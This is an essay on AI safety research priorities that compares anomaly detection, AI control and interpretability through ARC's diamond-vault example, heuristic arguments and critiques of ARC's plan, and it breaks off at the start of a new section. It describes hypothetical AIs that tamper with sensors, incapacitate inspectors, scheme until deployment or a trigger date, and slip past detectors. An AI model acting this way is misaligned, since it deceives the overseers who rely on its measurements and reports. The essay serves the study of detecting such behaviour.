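# Anomaly detection, AI control or interpretability: a disagreement over AI safety research priorities

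## What are anomaly detection, AI control and interpretability each meant to do?

Mechanistic anomaly detection, AI control and interpretability are three lines of research in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Researchers in all three worry that an AI's work could look good to the people checking it even though the outcome is bad. They disagree about how much people need to understand the AI's inner workings to deal with this problem, and so about where money and researchers should go. Mechanistic anomaly detection ("anomaly detection" from here on), the least known of the three, flags an output when the model's internal process for producing it differs from the one it uses on inputs that people already trust.

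The standard example is a diamond in a vault, from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The vault is a building full of sensors and actuators (locks, traps, anything a machine can move) that is too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI operates it. The core of this AI is a predictor that takes in the camera's view and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show afterwards. People rate the predicted footage, the developers train another model to imitate the ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions whose footage rates best. A person can follow some of these action sequences, but many are far too intricate, and the raters can judge those only by the footage.

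Scott Alexander describes the simplest way this can go wrong in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022). A thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens and leaves with the real one. The rater sees a diamond and marks the episode as good, so training pushes the AI towards helping thieves tape photographs to cameras. Training rewarded footage of a diamond, which the photograph supplies, so the thief has not outwitted the AI. Researchers call this measurement tampering, where an AI manipulates the measurements people use to judge it so that a bad outcome looks good.

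### Why more sensors only move the problem

One could install more cameras and point them at one another, put a pressure plate under the diamond, and send somebody in to look. Each of these adds a measurement, and Christiano and colleagues count the human inspector as one too. In their worst case, the vault's AI, probably together with other AI systems, incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself.

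The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit research group that published the vault example, also published *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, which describes cleverer versions and how each might fail. Developers could hide a sensor from the AI, but the AI might notice it or infer its location from the developers' past habits. They could also train a model to predict what any sensor would show, wherever it was placed. But that model learns only from sensors that exist, so its output for an imaginary one may be meaningless. Or it may correctly predict that the AI would have found and corrupted the imaginary sensor too.

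Or they could run an experiment afterwards, such as building an X-ray machine to see whether the room is empty, but the instruments may already be compromised. Worse, an experiment designed by an AI could plant evidence of tampering in an untouched room. Counting steps may not distinguish the two cases, even though exposing real tampering ought to take fewer steps than faking it. Suppose that 10N + 100 steps of tampering take N steps to undo. Then 200 steps of tampering take 10 steps to undo, which is easy to spot, but 1,100 take 100, about as many as faking the evidence from scratch, so the most heavily tampered room looks the most like an untouched one.

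The Alignment Research Center claims that these failures are possible but does not estimate how likely they are. Its *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* also makes the case for sensors. Developers can deploy many redundant sensors, study how each might fail, get help from other AI systems, and reject any plan that seems even slightly suspicious. It is hard to picture a human rebellion today succeeding without leaving a trace. One remaining worry is that if a "reading" is whatever number ends up in a dataset in some data centre, whoever controls the data centre controls the reading, however many cameras feed it. Another is that a world is fragile when the most capable AI systems would corrupt the sensors if they could, and fail only because the defenders are physically stronger. Gradually hardening the sensors might even produce systems that work well for years and then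 fail all at once.

Extra sensors make tampering harder, possibly much harder, but the search still selects for plans that get through any remaining gap.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution inside the predictor. To predict correctly that the camera will show a diamond after the thief has taped a photograph to it, the predictor must somehow represent the photograph, so it contains information that never appears on the screen. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to reveal what it internally represents about the world when its overseers cannot check. Measurement tampering is a convenient case of this problem to study because the hidden fact, whether the diamond is there, has a clear yes-or-no answer.

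To find out what the predictor represents, one could train an extra output, a "reporter", to answer questions using the predictor's own computation, training it on easy cases where people know the answer. Two very different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator puts what the predictor represents into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe and outputs that. The two give identical answers wherever people judge correctly, so the training data cannot separate them. If a labeller makes a mistake, the simulator fits the data better because it reproduces the mistake. When shown the taped photograph, the simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

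Anomaly detection drops the reporter and keeps one narrow question: does the diamond appear on camera for the usual reason?

### The anomaly detection task

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes collecting cases in which the diamond appears safe because it is safe, finding what about the model produces its predictions on those cases, and testing whether the same explanation holds for a new case. Mark Xu, one of the people behind the proposal, explained on the podcast AXRP (2023) that the anomaly lies in the mechanism rather than in the system's visible behaviour, which overseers may be unable to judge.

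Let f be a function from inputs X to the real numbers that combines the model with some property of its output, such as how strongly the model predicts a visible diamond. Let D be the trusted set of inputs, where people know or assume that the behaviour is normal, and let E[f] be the average of f over D. For a new input x\*, the task is to determine how much of the deviation f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that already explain the variation on D, and how much comes from something new.

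For experiments, Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) add an untrusted set of inputs, which may contain anomalies. The detector may train on these inputs, but they aren't labeled as normal or anomalous; with labels, this would be ordinary supervised learning. The detector then gives each input x a score s(x) and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold.

Ordinary outlier detection tests whether x\* itself looks odd, not whether the network processes it unusually. The network can process an odd input in the usual way, or an ordinary-looking one in an unusual way.

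"Anomalous mechanism" has no generally accepted definition, and Jenner and colleagues think finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. The Alignment Research Center hopes to get a definition from heuristic arguments, which are explanations that fall short of proof. Meanwhile, experimenters pick a score and hope it tracks the intuitive idea.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) computes one such score using probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. The outputs of the probes at every layer form a vector v for each example. The researchers fit a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ to the vectors from trusted examples only, then score a new case by its Mahalanobis distance, √((v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ)). This is the distance from the trusted average, scaled by how much trusted cases vary in each direction. The method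 relies on the assumption that anomalous cases are statistical outliers in the network's behaviour, which *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) makes explicit in its comparison of many detectors.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, work with the model's weights rather than its activations. They make many small changes to the weights and record how the model's loss (its training error) on a new case moves with its losses on trusted examples. Because the new case has no correct label, they use the model's own prediction as the label. If two cases depend on the same mechanism in the model, their losses should rise and fall together. By default, the score is the average correlation with the trusted set, and a weak correlation marks the case as suspect.

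### A toy network

A very small network shows why a detector doesn't need labels for the model's parts. Suppose it has two internal components. The first, h₁, equals 1 when the diamond is in the vault. The second, h₂, equals 1 when someone has put a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The output y equals 1, meaning "the camera will show a diamond", if either component equals 1.

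Researchers study this network only on a trusted set in which nobody touched the camera. In that set, h₂ is always 0 and seems irrelevant. Their partial explanation, y = h₁, fits everything they have seen, including robberies in plain view.

| Case | h₁ | h₂ | Output expected from y = h₁ | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place (trusted) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Robbery in plain view (trusted) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
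| Robbery behind a screen (untrusted) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the explanation predicts no diamond on camera, but the network outputs a diamond. Something outside the explanation must have driven the output, so the detector flags the case.

The check works the same way without the descriptions of h₁ and h₂, since y should still equal h₁ and doesn't. The detector has to identify which components account for the output on the trusted set, but not what they stand for, so it doesn't require anyone to have thought of screens. Understanding the network on all inputs would require working out what h₂ does, which is hard when no human has come up with that method of tampering.

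The toy example is easier than a real case, though, because its tampering component is a separate unit that is inactive on every trusted input. If the trusted set had accidentally included a few screened robberies, a careful fit would have included h₂, and screens would have counted as normal. In a real network, researchers also need an automatic way to find the partial explanation among an enormous number of candidates.

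### What control and interpretability aim at

AI control aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm even if they try to. Researchers assume that a model might be hostile and design limits and checks so that any attempt to cause harm fails or is caught in time.

Interpretability research aims to explain, in terms people can follow, how a model computes its outputs. If it succeeds, overseers can find out what a model represents without training the model to report it. In the easiest case, a single neuron tracks whether the diamond is in the room, and overseers can just look at that neuron. Christiano and colleagues point to the hard cases, where a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the model's internals. In those cases, an interpreter can end up inventing the structure she hoped to find, and she needs a way to decide which of several interpretations is right.

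The three approaches require different things. In the vault example, an interpretability researcher looks for where the predictor represents the screen. She needs the model's weights and activations, and a correct translation of them into human terms, which is much harder to get. If she gets one, she can tell the raters what is wrong with the plan, and her understanding will be useful for many purposes besides detecting tampering.

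Building a detector requires the same access to the model and a trusted set, and the detector produces one number per case. Nobody can tell from that number whether a thief taped up a photograph or the lights merely went out, so somebody must then investigate or discard the plan. Keenan and colleagues think fully reverse-engineering large networks is intractable, and they see the detector as a first stage that flags cases to be examined with interpretability.

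A control researcher doesn't need to know how the predictor works internally. She needs a sound estimate of the worst it could do and some control over its actions. For example, she might keep the vault's AI from using any actuator that can reach the cameras, or have a weaker system that she trusts review each plan before it runs. These measures limit the damage, though she may never learn why the AI proposed a bad plan.

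These approaches overlap. A detector could serve as one of the checks in a control arrangement, and Jenner and colleagues expect that any interpretability good enough to be useful would solve current detection tasks quite easily. They also acknowledge the view that control makes anomaly detection unnecessary in the short term. The case for investing separately in detection therefore depends on whether it works before good interpretability is available and whether it catches things that control would miss.

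### Grading a detector

Because a detector outputs a number, researchers can grade it without arguing about what "understanding" means. Most report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen anomalous case above a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.0.

If four normal cases have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and two anomalous cases have scores of 5 and 8, there are eight pairs of one anomalous and one normal case. The anomaly at 8 scores higher than all four normal cases and the anomaly at 5 scores higher than three, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875.

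Whoever uses the detector has to choose a threshold. If it flags everything above 4, it catches both anomalies but flags one of the four normal cases. Its false alarm rate, the share of normal cases it flags, is 25%. With the threshold at 7, the false alarm rate falls to zero, but the detector misses one of the two anomalies.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless. Suppose that 2% of normal cases score above every anomaly and the other 98% score below every anomaly, which gives an AUROC of 0.98. An overseer who can flag only 1% of normal cases has to set the threshold above all the anomalies, and so catches none of them. AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare anomalies are. Among a million normal cases and ten anomalous ones, a false alarm rate of 1% produces 10,000 false flags. Even if the detector catches all ten anomalies, only about one flag in every thousand will be a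 real anomaly.

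## Why did the Alignment Research Center bet on detecting unusual reasons?

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021. By late 2022 he had moved almost all of its research onto one idea, which was to explain why the diamond normally appears on camera and then check whether the same explanation covers a new case. He set out the argument in the center's 2022 post on anomaly detection, which describes joint work with Mark Xu.

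### Explaining the ordinary case first

Christiano starts by pointing out how specific a prediction of a diamond is. Millions of pixels have to be arranged in a particular way, several cameras have to show the diamond consistently from different angles, and it has to stay in the same place from frame to frame. Random outputs would essentially never look like this, so something in the network must account for the pattern.

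Christiano wants an explanation, π, of why the predictor shows diamonds, in terms of its weights and the kind of inputs it receives. He sets aside the explanation that its developers trained it to match reality, because once training ends, the weights alone determine what the network computes. π will differ from network to network. A simple predictor might treat a diamond as a basic object whose properties never change, while a predictor that simulates physics might produce the same pictures from light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms.

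Now suppose the predictor shows a diamond on a new input, but a robber has swapped the diamond for a fake between two frames. Under π, the picture stays the same because the atoms reflecting the light stay where they are. π doesn't explain this picture, which stayed the same because the robber studied the diamond and built something that looks like it. This is true even if the copy is exact down to the last atom. The atoms normally stay in place because small jolts can't shift them, whereas the robber gave them an enormous jolt and engineered the result to look unchanged. Christiano suspects that nobody can steal the diamond and keep a diamond on camera for the normal reason. If somebody did, he thinks, we might as well say that the diamond wasn't stolen.

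The method doesn't require anyone to read π, which plays the part that y = h₁ played in the toy network. A computer could find, store and apply it. Christiano thinks an AI could often carry out plans that no human could understand, as long as the diamond still appears on camera by the usual mechanism. So the method doesn't depend on interpretability succeeding first, although he hoped it would give interpretability researchers concrete tasks for measuring their progress.

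### One method for two failures

Christiano thought the same test might catch scheming, where a model behaves well to gain the chance to pursue other goals later. His example is a predictor that wants as many paperclips as possible. During training it predicts accurately because it works out that it must do so to survive. After deployment it deliberately gives wrong answers to help a robot rebellion.

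The same parts of the network are active in training and deployment, but the model's answers vary for different reasons. In training, the decision to answer honestly stays fixed and the answers vary with the model's beliefs, whereas in deployment they vary with its strategy. An explanation fitted to the training period depends on the decision staying fixed, so it stops working when the decision changes.

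Xu gave a simpler version to Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP. An AI checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50, and kills everyone from day 50 onwards. Training covers only the first 40 days. Any account of why the AI behaves well in training has to include the step "the date check always comes out true". On day 50 it comes out false, and the detector can raise an alarm without knowing what the AI will do next. Nobody needs to have seen a catastrophe beforehand. (A harmless new date could set off the same alarm, which is a serious problem in its own right.)

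A similar approach applies to very rare failures. Suppose developers have a million clean cases and flag any mechanism that appears in none of them. Xu estimates a false alarm rate of around one in a million if new cases come from the same source, because a mechanism much more common than that would probably have appeared already. But this reasoning covers only one mechanism at a time, so a network with thousands of rare but harmless mechanisms would set off correspondingly more false alarms.

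When the detector flags a case, the developers can shut the system down and retrain it on that case. Christiano admits this may not be enough, because sometimes even a brief shutdown could cause a catastrophe, and sometimes nobody will be able to judge the flagged case properly.

The approach appealed to the center because one detector would cover both an AI that fakes its measurements and an AI that bides its time, which safety researchers had tended to treat as separate problems. In both, the AI's actions look good because of a mechanism that wasn't at work in training.

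### Explanations that fall short of proof

All of this depends on a definition of "explanation", and Christiano said in 2022 that the centre didn't have an adequate one. Requiring a proof would be too strict. Xu compares the problem to a ball rolling down a ramp. To prove the ball's final speed in a simulation that tracks every particle, you would more or less have to run the whole simulation. A physicist ignores air and friction, sets the potential energy the ball loses equal to the kinetic energy it gains, and gets a good answer in one line. She can then correct that answer if someone points out a strong wind.

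Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu tried to make this kind of reasoning exact in a 2022 paper, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. As Xu describes it, they want two things. A heuristic estimator produces a best guess for some quantity. A heuristic argument is a list of facts that the estimator should take into account. With no argument to go on, the estimator presumes that quantities are independent, so the average of a product is the product of the averages:

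E[AB] = E[A] · E[B]

If an argument points out that A and B tend to rise and fall together, the estimator adds their covariance:

E[AB] = E[A] · E[B] + Cov(A, B)

A later argument can change the estimate again, which can't happen to a proved result.

Xu's example is a vault with a camera and a scale. During training, each registers a diamond half the time. If they were independent, both would register one in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases, but they do so in 50%. The difference of 25 percentage points is the covariance, and the explanation for it is that the vault really does contain a diamond half the time, which sets off both instruments. Once the estimator takes that into account, its estimate rises from 25% to 50%.

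For a neural network, the crudest estimator starts with the average of each input and calculates the averages layer by layer, treating all values as independent. Xu expects this to work fairly well on networks with random weights, but it makes elementary mistakes. For example, a number that is +1 or −1 with equal chance has an average of 0, so assuming independence gives its square an average of 0 × 0 = 0, even though the square is always 1. Tracking variances, covariances and their higher-order counterparts (together called cumulants) corrects such mistakes but takes more computation.

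An estimator that accepts corrections can also be manipulated. Someone who wants a high estimate of a long sum can look through the terms and report only the positive ones. Xu's remedy is to give the estimator everything the searcher looked at, including the discarded terms. If the searcher didn't know the values in advance, the evidence should then be fair on average. This remedy is especially important for a large model, where the searcher may well be another AI. In 2023 Xu wasn't sure how the problem would turn out.

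Christiano wasn't committed to this formalism. He thought causal scrubbing, Redwood Research's method for testing explanations of what a network does, might supply a usable definition instead.

### Looking for an explanation that leaves the new case out

A trusted set may contain a little unnoticed tampering, or the model may assign a small probability to tampering even on clean cases. A complete explanation of the set would then include tampering, so the detector would treat tampering as normal. This is the weakness already seen in the toy network.

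Christiano's answer is to search for the explanation least favourable to the new case. Suppose the diamond can appear safe for N separate reasons, with probabilities p₁ to p_N on the trusted set. The developers don't know which reasons are bad. But they prepared the set carefully, and they believe that the bad reasons together make up no more than a small share ε of the total. Christiano calls a collection of reasons S "plausibly good" if it covers the rest:

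Σ p_k over S ≥ (1 − ε) · (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)

The detector checks a new case against every collection of reasons that explains nearly all of the trusted set, and flags the case if any of those collections doesn't explain it. The truly good reasons, whichever they are, form one such collection.

Xu's vault shows how this works when the instruments are faulty. Suppose the diamond is missing half the time, and that when it is missing, the camera and the scale each misfire one time in a thousand, independently. Both misfire in one in a million of those cases, so the real diamond accounts for about 99.9999% of the occasions when both instruments register one. Xu talks of requiring an explanation to cover 99.9% of what happens in training. An explanation that leaves out the double misfire easily meets that threshold, but one that leaves out the diamond doesn't.

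If a thief rigs both instruments, only the fact that both misfired explains the readings. At least one acceptable explanation leaves out this double misfire, so the detector flags the case. When the diamond is in place, every acceptable explanation includes the diamond and accounts for the readings, so the detector doesn't flag the case.

If ε is smaller than the true share of tampering, tampering may survive in every acceptable explanation, but if ε is too large, the detector can discard rare legitimate reasons. Christiano gives the example of a diamond that looks stable for a billion equally common reasons, all innocent, with ε set to one in a billion. The detector can't distinguish any one of these reasons from tampering. He considers such false alarms mild and manageable.

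Real explanations won't divide neatly into a list of reasons. The search must keep or drop whole mechanisms, because the test would be meaningless if the search could choose among individual cases.

### Can a detector always tell two mechanisms apart?

A detector also has to run in a reasonable time. The Alignment Research Center's "plan A" assumed that there is an efficient way to distinguish any two sufficiently different mechanisms. In its post on distinguishing mechanisms, Christiano guesses that there is a 20% chance that some exact version of this claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

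His hardest case comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a smaller number a, computing aⁿ, and seeing whether the remainder on division by n is a. Primes always pass, but so do a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. A prime passes because it is prime, while 561 passes because of a run of coincidences. Subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560.

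Suppose people knew only the Fermat test and asked a computer for a "prime" with some extra property that is rare among primes and common among composites. They might well get a Carmichael number, which is a composite that passes the test. A smiling face on camera is like passing the test, and a happy person is like being prime. A search for plans that produce smiling faces could end in tampering, and nothing in the predictor would readily separate the tampered faces from the real ones.

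There are better tests for primes, such as the Rabin–Miller test, which also checks smaller powers. For 561, the remainder of 2²⁸⁰ is 1, as it would be for many primes, but the remainder of 2¹⁴⁰ is 67. So 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561 other than 1 and −1, and no such root exists modulo a prime. The primes are therefore not a counterexample to plan A, and Christiano didn't know of one.

He was still sceptical. Mathematicians had the Fermat test long before they had stronger primality tests, and he did not think the first led automatically to the others. Training a network could likewise produce the predictor without producing anything that separates its mechanisms. Failing to find counterexamples is also weak evidence while nobody can say precisely what "different mechanisms" means.

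If plan A fails because no efficient procedure for recognising tampering exists, interpretability researchers won't have one either, however well they understand the model. Training a model to report honestly fails too, because there is no such procedure for the model to learn. Christiano's 80% doubt therefore gives funders no reason to prefer interpretability to anomaly detection, but it does give them a reason to support measures that don't depend on recognising tampering, such as hardening the sensors. He adds that even in a pessimistic world, these difficulties might stay manageable for a long time, possibly until well after AI systems become superhuman.

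### Why Xu wanted a worst-case method

The centre wanted a method that would work on any network training might produce, so one exotic counterexample was enough to make its researchers start over. Xu described this to Filan as "going for the throat". He wanted estimators that work on every computational object, with neural networks as just one example, and explanations that contain no experimental measurements.

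A scheming AI, for example, behaves well in every test because it is waiting for a situation that isn't a test. An explanation that fills a gap with "and we observed that it behaves well here" assumes what is in doubt. If the explanation comes entirely from the network's workings, and the detector confirms that the same workings produced a new output, then the good record from training carries over to the new case, and Xu hoped this would provide something close to a guarantee.

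He also complained that a good score in experiments was weak evidence of progress on the real problem. Simple methods such as retraining or fine-tuning already did well on the available tasks, in ways he didn't expect to carry over to harder ones.

Christiano was more interested in experiments. He suggested a contest over backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network misbehave. The defender would commit to a detection method first, and the attacker would then choose how to plant the backdoor. If he had become confident that the defender would reliably win, he would have changed his view of whether the approach could work. He also wanted tests on distinctions that arise naturally, such as whether a language model makes a character scream because it represents her as scared or as excited.

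Xu estimated a one in seven chance that everything would work out roughly as planned within about five years. He thought the most likely result was that nothing would work, but he expected that if anything did, most of it would. Those odds can justify having a small theoretical group pursue a general solution, but not relying on it to succeed. A plan like this also gives outsiders little to inspect along the way.

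Xu said he expected the hardest part to be defining heuristic arguments in a form that a search could find. He thought the plan was unlikely to fail at the next step, using the arguments.

### The centre's work in 2026

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center devoted about a third of its research to working out how to detect anomalies from explanations. But *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which was online by June 2026, lists five ingredients of the centre's current plan and marks only anomaly detection "(Optional)". The Mike of the title is almost certainly Mike Winer, a physicist whom a visitor names as his host at the centre in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025). Winer stresses that he speaks for himself, not the organisation.

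In the plan he describes, researchers monitor a model during training and record structure as it forms in the weights. They turn that structure into advice for an estimator, which calculates a safety-relevant quantity, such as the probability that the model causes a catastrophe. Developers then train the model to lower the estimate.

The estimators are based on the Matching Sampling Principle. Sampling, the ordinary way to learn how a network behaves on average, means running it on many random inputs and averaging the results. The principle is a conjecture that for every architecture and every level of precision, some estimator that works from the weights does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. Such an estimator is appealing for safety because it might measure the risk of failures too rare for sampling to find. If a model fails once in a billion inputs,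 for example, a million test runs will almost certainly show no failures.

Winer calls such estimators "mechanistic" and concedes that the word has no clear definition. The working rule is never to assume that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have. He illustrates it with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, roughly a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose you check 100 numbers, and 60 score +1 and 40 score −1. Sampling gives an estimate of (60 − 40)/100 = 0.2. A mechanistic estimator uses a default of zero for the total of the unchecked scores, so its estimate is 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002. Moving away from that default requires an argument that shows why it is wrong.

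The centre has an algorithm that estimates the average output of multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of layered network, on random inputs using less computation than sampling. Jacob Hilton, the centre's vice-president of research, has announced a public contest to improve such algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

But these networks have random weights, unlike the trained models people worry about. Training creates structure, and the estimator will give wrong answers unless someone supplies a description of that structure. Winer writes that the group doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind. Until it does, the results can't be used directly to make a trained model safe.

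The centre also insists on watching the training, because studying the finished network might not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from the finished code beyond its inputs and outputs. If a trained network were like that, studying it afterwards would be hopeless for both interpretability and the centre's own methods.

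Winer writes that nobody has turned the hope for anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone produced serious evidence for it. He can't begin to say how it would work, and he doubts that anyone else at the centre can. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but they have mostly set the work aside while they try to understand why models perform well.

Xu had expected defining and finding explanations to be difficult, and thought that using them was the safer step. As of 2026, both steps are unfinished, and no one has precisely stated the use he had in mind. Christiano had hoped to solve scheming and the vault problem together. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe deals with scheming, provided someone can define a catastrophe mathematically. It doesn't deal with the vault, because under a definition that relies on camera footage, a world in which someone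 has hacked the cameras would still count as safe. Winer recognises this, and would value a working anomaly detector partly because it might distinguish a good world from one that only looks good. He calls the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of the agenda.

We can infer little from this about the cruder detectors that other groups have built. The centre put its own version aside to work first on explaining why models perform well, and the cruder detectors don't rely on such explanations.

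Christiano has returned as the centre's executive director after a period in government. He still believes the intuition behind anomaly detection, that explaining a regularity will help developers define training goals in terms of its causes. He hasn't developed the idea recently because he expects the bottleneck to be finding explanations at all. He gives the centre about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

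David Matolcsi, a former researcher whose critical posts the Alignment Research Center features on its site, puts the chance near zero. His main worry concerns facts that have no explanation inside the network. For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" only because the training text did. If an explanation may treat some facts as given, it could also treat "the model behaves well when asked" as given, and so miss scheming. Christiano now answers that the centre will take only facts about the data as given, prefer the simplest ones, and explain all the computation. "The model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so it shouldn't qualify. He says the centre could test this once it can explain networks on purely computational tasks, which it can't yet do.

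Hilton replied to Matolcsi with a different defence. He thinks the best case for the research is its intermediate goal, a formal theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. He expects such a theory to be useful for something, and probably for a lot, as the ability to interpret networks completely would be. He sees anomaly detection as a test case that helps to refine the theory and that the centre can revise or drop.

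That is a reasonable argument for funding research on explanations, but not for funding anomaly detection in particular. After more discussion, Hilton also conceded that any realistic use in alignment will have to deal with Matolcsi's unexplained facts, since every model worth worrying about learns from real data.

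## Can harmful behaviour be told apart from a merely new situation?

David Matolcsi doubts that the alarms would mean much, even if the Alignment Research Center (ARC) found a precise definition of an explanation and a computer could check every new case against it. He objects that anomaly detection can flag behaviour that is new but harmless, and miss harmful behaviour that is familiar. Matolcsi worked on the theory at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, and his critique of it begins with *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025).

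### The honest guard and the new robber

Matolcsi imagines an AI guarding a diamond in a vault, whose trusted cases contain no nanobots. A robber uses a swarm of nanobots to pick up the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's down, so the diamond falls back into place before it leaves the vault. The cameras show a diamond, and it really is there, but the defence relied on physics that no trusted case used, so it is unclear whether the diamond stayed there for the usual reason. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that anyone could draw a line that counts this defence as normal and camera tampering as anomalous.

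Christiano had already seen this problem in an appendix to the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post, which gives three ways for the diamond to appear safe: nobody tries to steal it, somebody tries and the AI stops them, or somebody tampers with the sensors. Suppose the trusted set contains no attempted robberies. A detector sensitive enough to distinguish tampering from a clever defence may also distinguish a clever defence from a night when nobody tries to steal the diamond. It would then flag the defence as anomalous, just as it flags tampering.

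Matolcsi expects constant false alarms, perhaps whenever a robber brings a slightly different drill. His colleagues thought that only much more outlandish events would trigger one. He adds that the disagreement may not be meaningful yet, because nobody has an algorithm whose false alarms could be counted. In a reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Hilton named false alarms among the objections he finds most serious, although he still defends the research.

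Christiano had reasons to continue anyway, besides his view that an AI can do superhuman work without new mechanisms. He thought that if the worry is scheming, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation for people to review. He conceded that this doesn't help with the vault, where the detector has to work in unfamiliar situations. For that case, he hoped to use the relationships between several sensors.

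A forum user called Vaniver commented on the Alignment Research Center's post that in the typical important case, people want something done for an unusual reason. For example, if an AI designs the first cure for a cancer, nobody can check that it works "for the normal reason", because there are no earlier cures to compare it with. Christiano answered that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, but can *be* healthy for an unusual one.

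This answer at least draws a line between harmful and merely new behaviour. The diamond can be kept in the vault in a new way, as long as its image reaches the screen in the usual way. But an explanation of the image covers every cause from the nanobots to the pixels, and Christiano accepts that a detector with a single sensor can't determine which of those causes people care about.

### A schemer acting for its usual reason

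Matolcsi's other worry concerns a model that has been scheming from the start. In training it behaves well because that is the best available way to gain power, and later it attacks its overseers because attacking has become the best way. Under this description its reason is the same throughout, so a detector that looks for new reasons can be expected to miss the attack. A narrower description of the "usual reason" would catch the attack but would also flag more harmless new situations. Matolcsi never understood why his colleagues believed there had to be an acceptable line between the two.

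Vikrant Varma had raised a similar objection in 2022, also in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's post. Deceptive reasoning might already help produce the model's training behaviour, for example because the model has read about anomaly detection. That reasoning would then be part of the normal explanation.

Christiano's reply builds on his point that a schemer's decision to answer honestly stays fixed throughout training. Replacing the reasoning behind that decision with the constant "tell the truth" would leave the training behaviour exactly the same, so there is an explanation of all the training behaviour that omits the strategic reasoning. This explanation can't account for a lie, so the search for the least favourable explanation should find it and flag the lie.

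Jenner similarly argues that "the model is pursuing its goals" is not enough to explain any particular output, because it omits why the model expects that output to serve its goals. During an attempted takeover, a good enough explanation would have to include the model's belief that it can now succeed, which it never held in training. Jenner is still uneasy about this scenario because the "trusted" cases come from an AI that was already scheming. He would rely on the detector as the sole defence only if he were highly confident in it.

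These replies are fairly convincing for a model that behaved perfectly throughout training. They are weaker against another possibility Matolcsi raises, that the model was already committing small acts of subversion that nobody noticed. In that case, the decision to tell the truth wasn't constant, and the trusted set already contains cases where the model believed it could get away with subversion. Christiano's allowance for a small share of bad cases might cover this, if somebody guessed a high enough share. The replies also don't address the case of the honest guard, because a detector fine-grained enough to react to a new belief about takeover will probably react to many innocent new beliefs as well.

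### Checking a fast model against a slow one

Because "anomaly" is hard to define, the centre often worked on an easier problem that it calls safe distillation. Developers trust a model, T, but it is very slow because it reasons at length before each answer. They train a second model, U, to give the same answers much faster. However, U might be a schemer that answers well only until it recognises that training is over.

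If every question has a yes-or-no answer, an anomaly is a case where U gives a different answer from the one T would have given, so nobody has to decide what counts as a usual reason. The remaining difficulty is that the detector can't run T to check, because it is allowed only about as much time as U takes.

This isn't obviously impossible, because U learned to solve the same problems as T, and some part of U may still contain the right answer when U's output is a lie. As Matolcsi remembers it, the vague plan was to find the parts of U that play the same role as particular steps in T's reasoning, and to read T's answer from them.

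Matolcsi gives a chess example to show why he considers this hopeless. Let T be the minimax algorithm, which plays out every possible move and every reply to the end of the game, then picks the move with the best guaranteed result. Let U be a strong neural network. The two often choose the same move, and the task is to notice when U plays a bad move on purpose. The two agree because both play chess well, but U can't contain anything like T's tree of positions, which grows exponentially with the length of the game. Matolcsi can't imagine which of U's activations would correspond to which part of the tree.

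He thinks more realistic cases are similarly bad. U might answer in a single pass through the network while T writes a long chain of reasoning. If T can also search the web or consult people, the reason the two agree depends partly on what is on the web, which nobody can work out from U's weights.

In his 2026 reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Christiano claimed that the centre should be able to calculate how much a chess network's chance of beating a particular opponent falls when it loses its queen, and more accurately than by playing out a batch of games. This wouldn't require matching the network to minimax. But the result would be an average over many games, and an accurate average doesn't reveal the one game in which the network gives its queen away deliberately.

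Matolcsi understands the centre to regard safe distillation as a problem it must solve on the way to general anomaly detection. He concludes that having a slow trusted model barely helps, and that researchers will have to learn what is normal from examples anyway. Most of the centre's theoretical work in his last half-year there assumed some slow but reliable checker, so if he is right, much of its effort went into a problem that does little to advance general anomaly detection.

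### Inside and outside the trusted range

Learning from examples raises the question of how much the examples can cover. Jenner uses a story about a small company staffed entirely by AIs to distinguish two situations.

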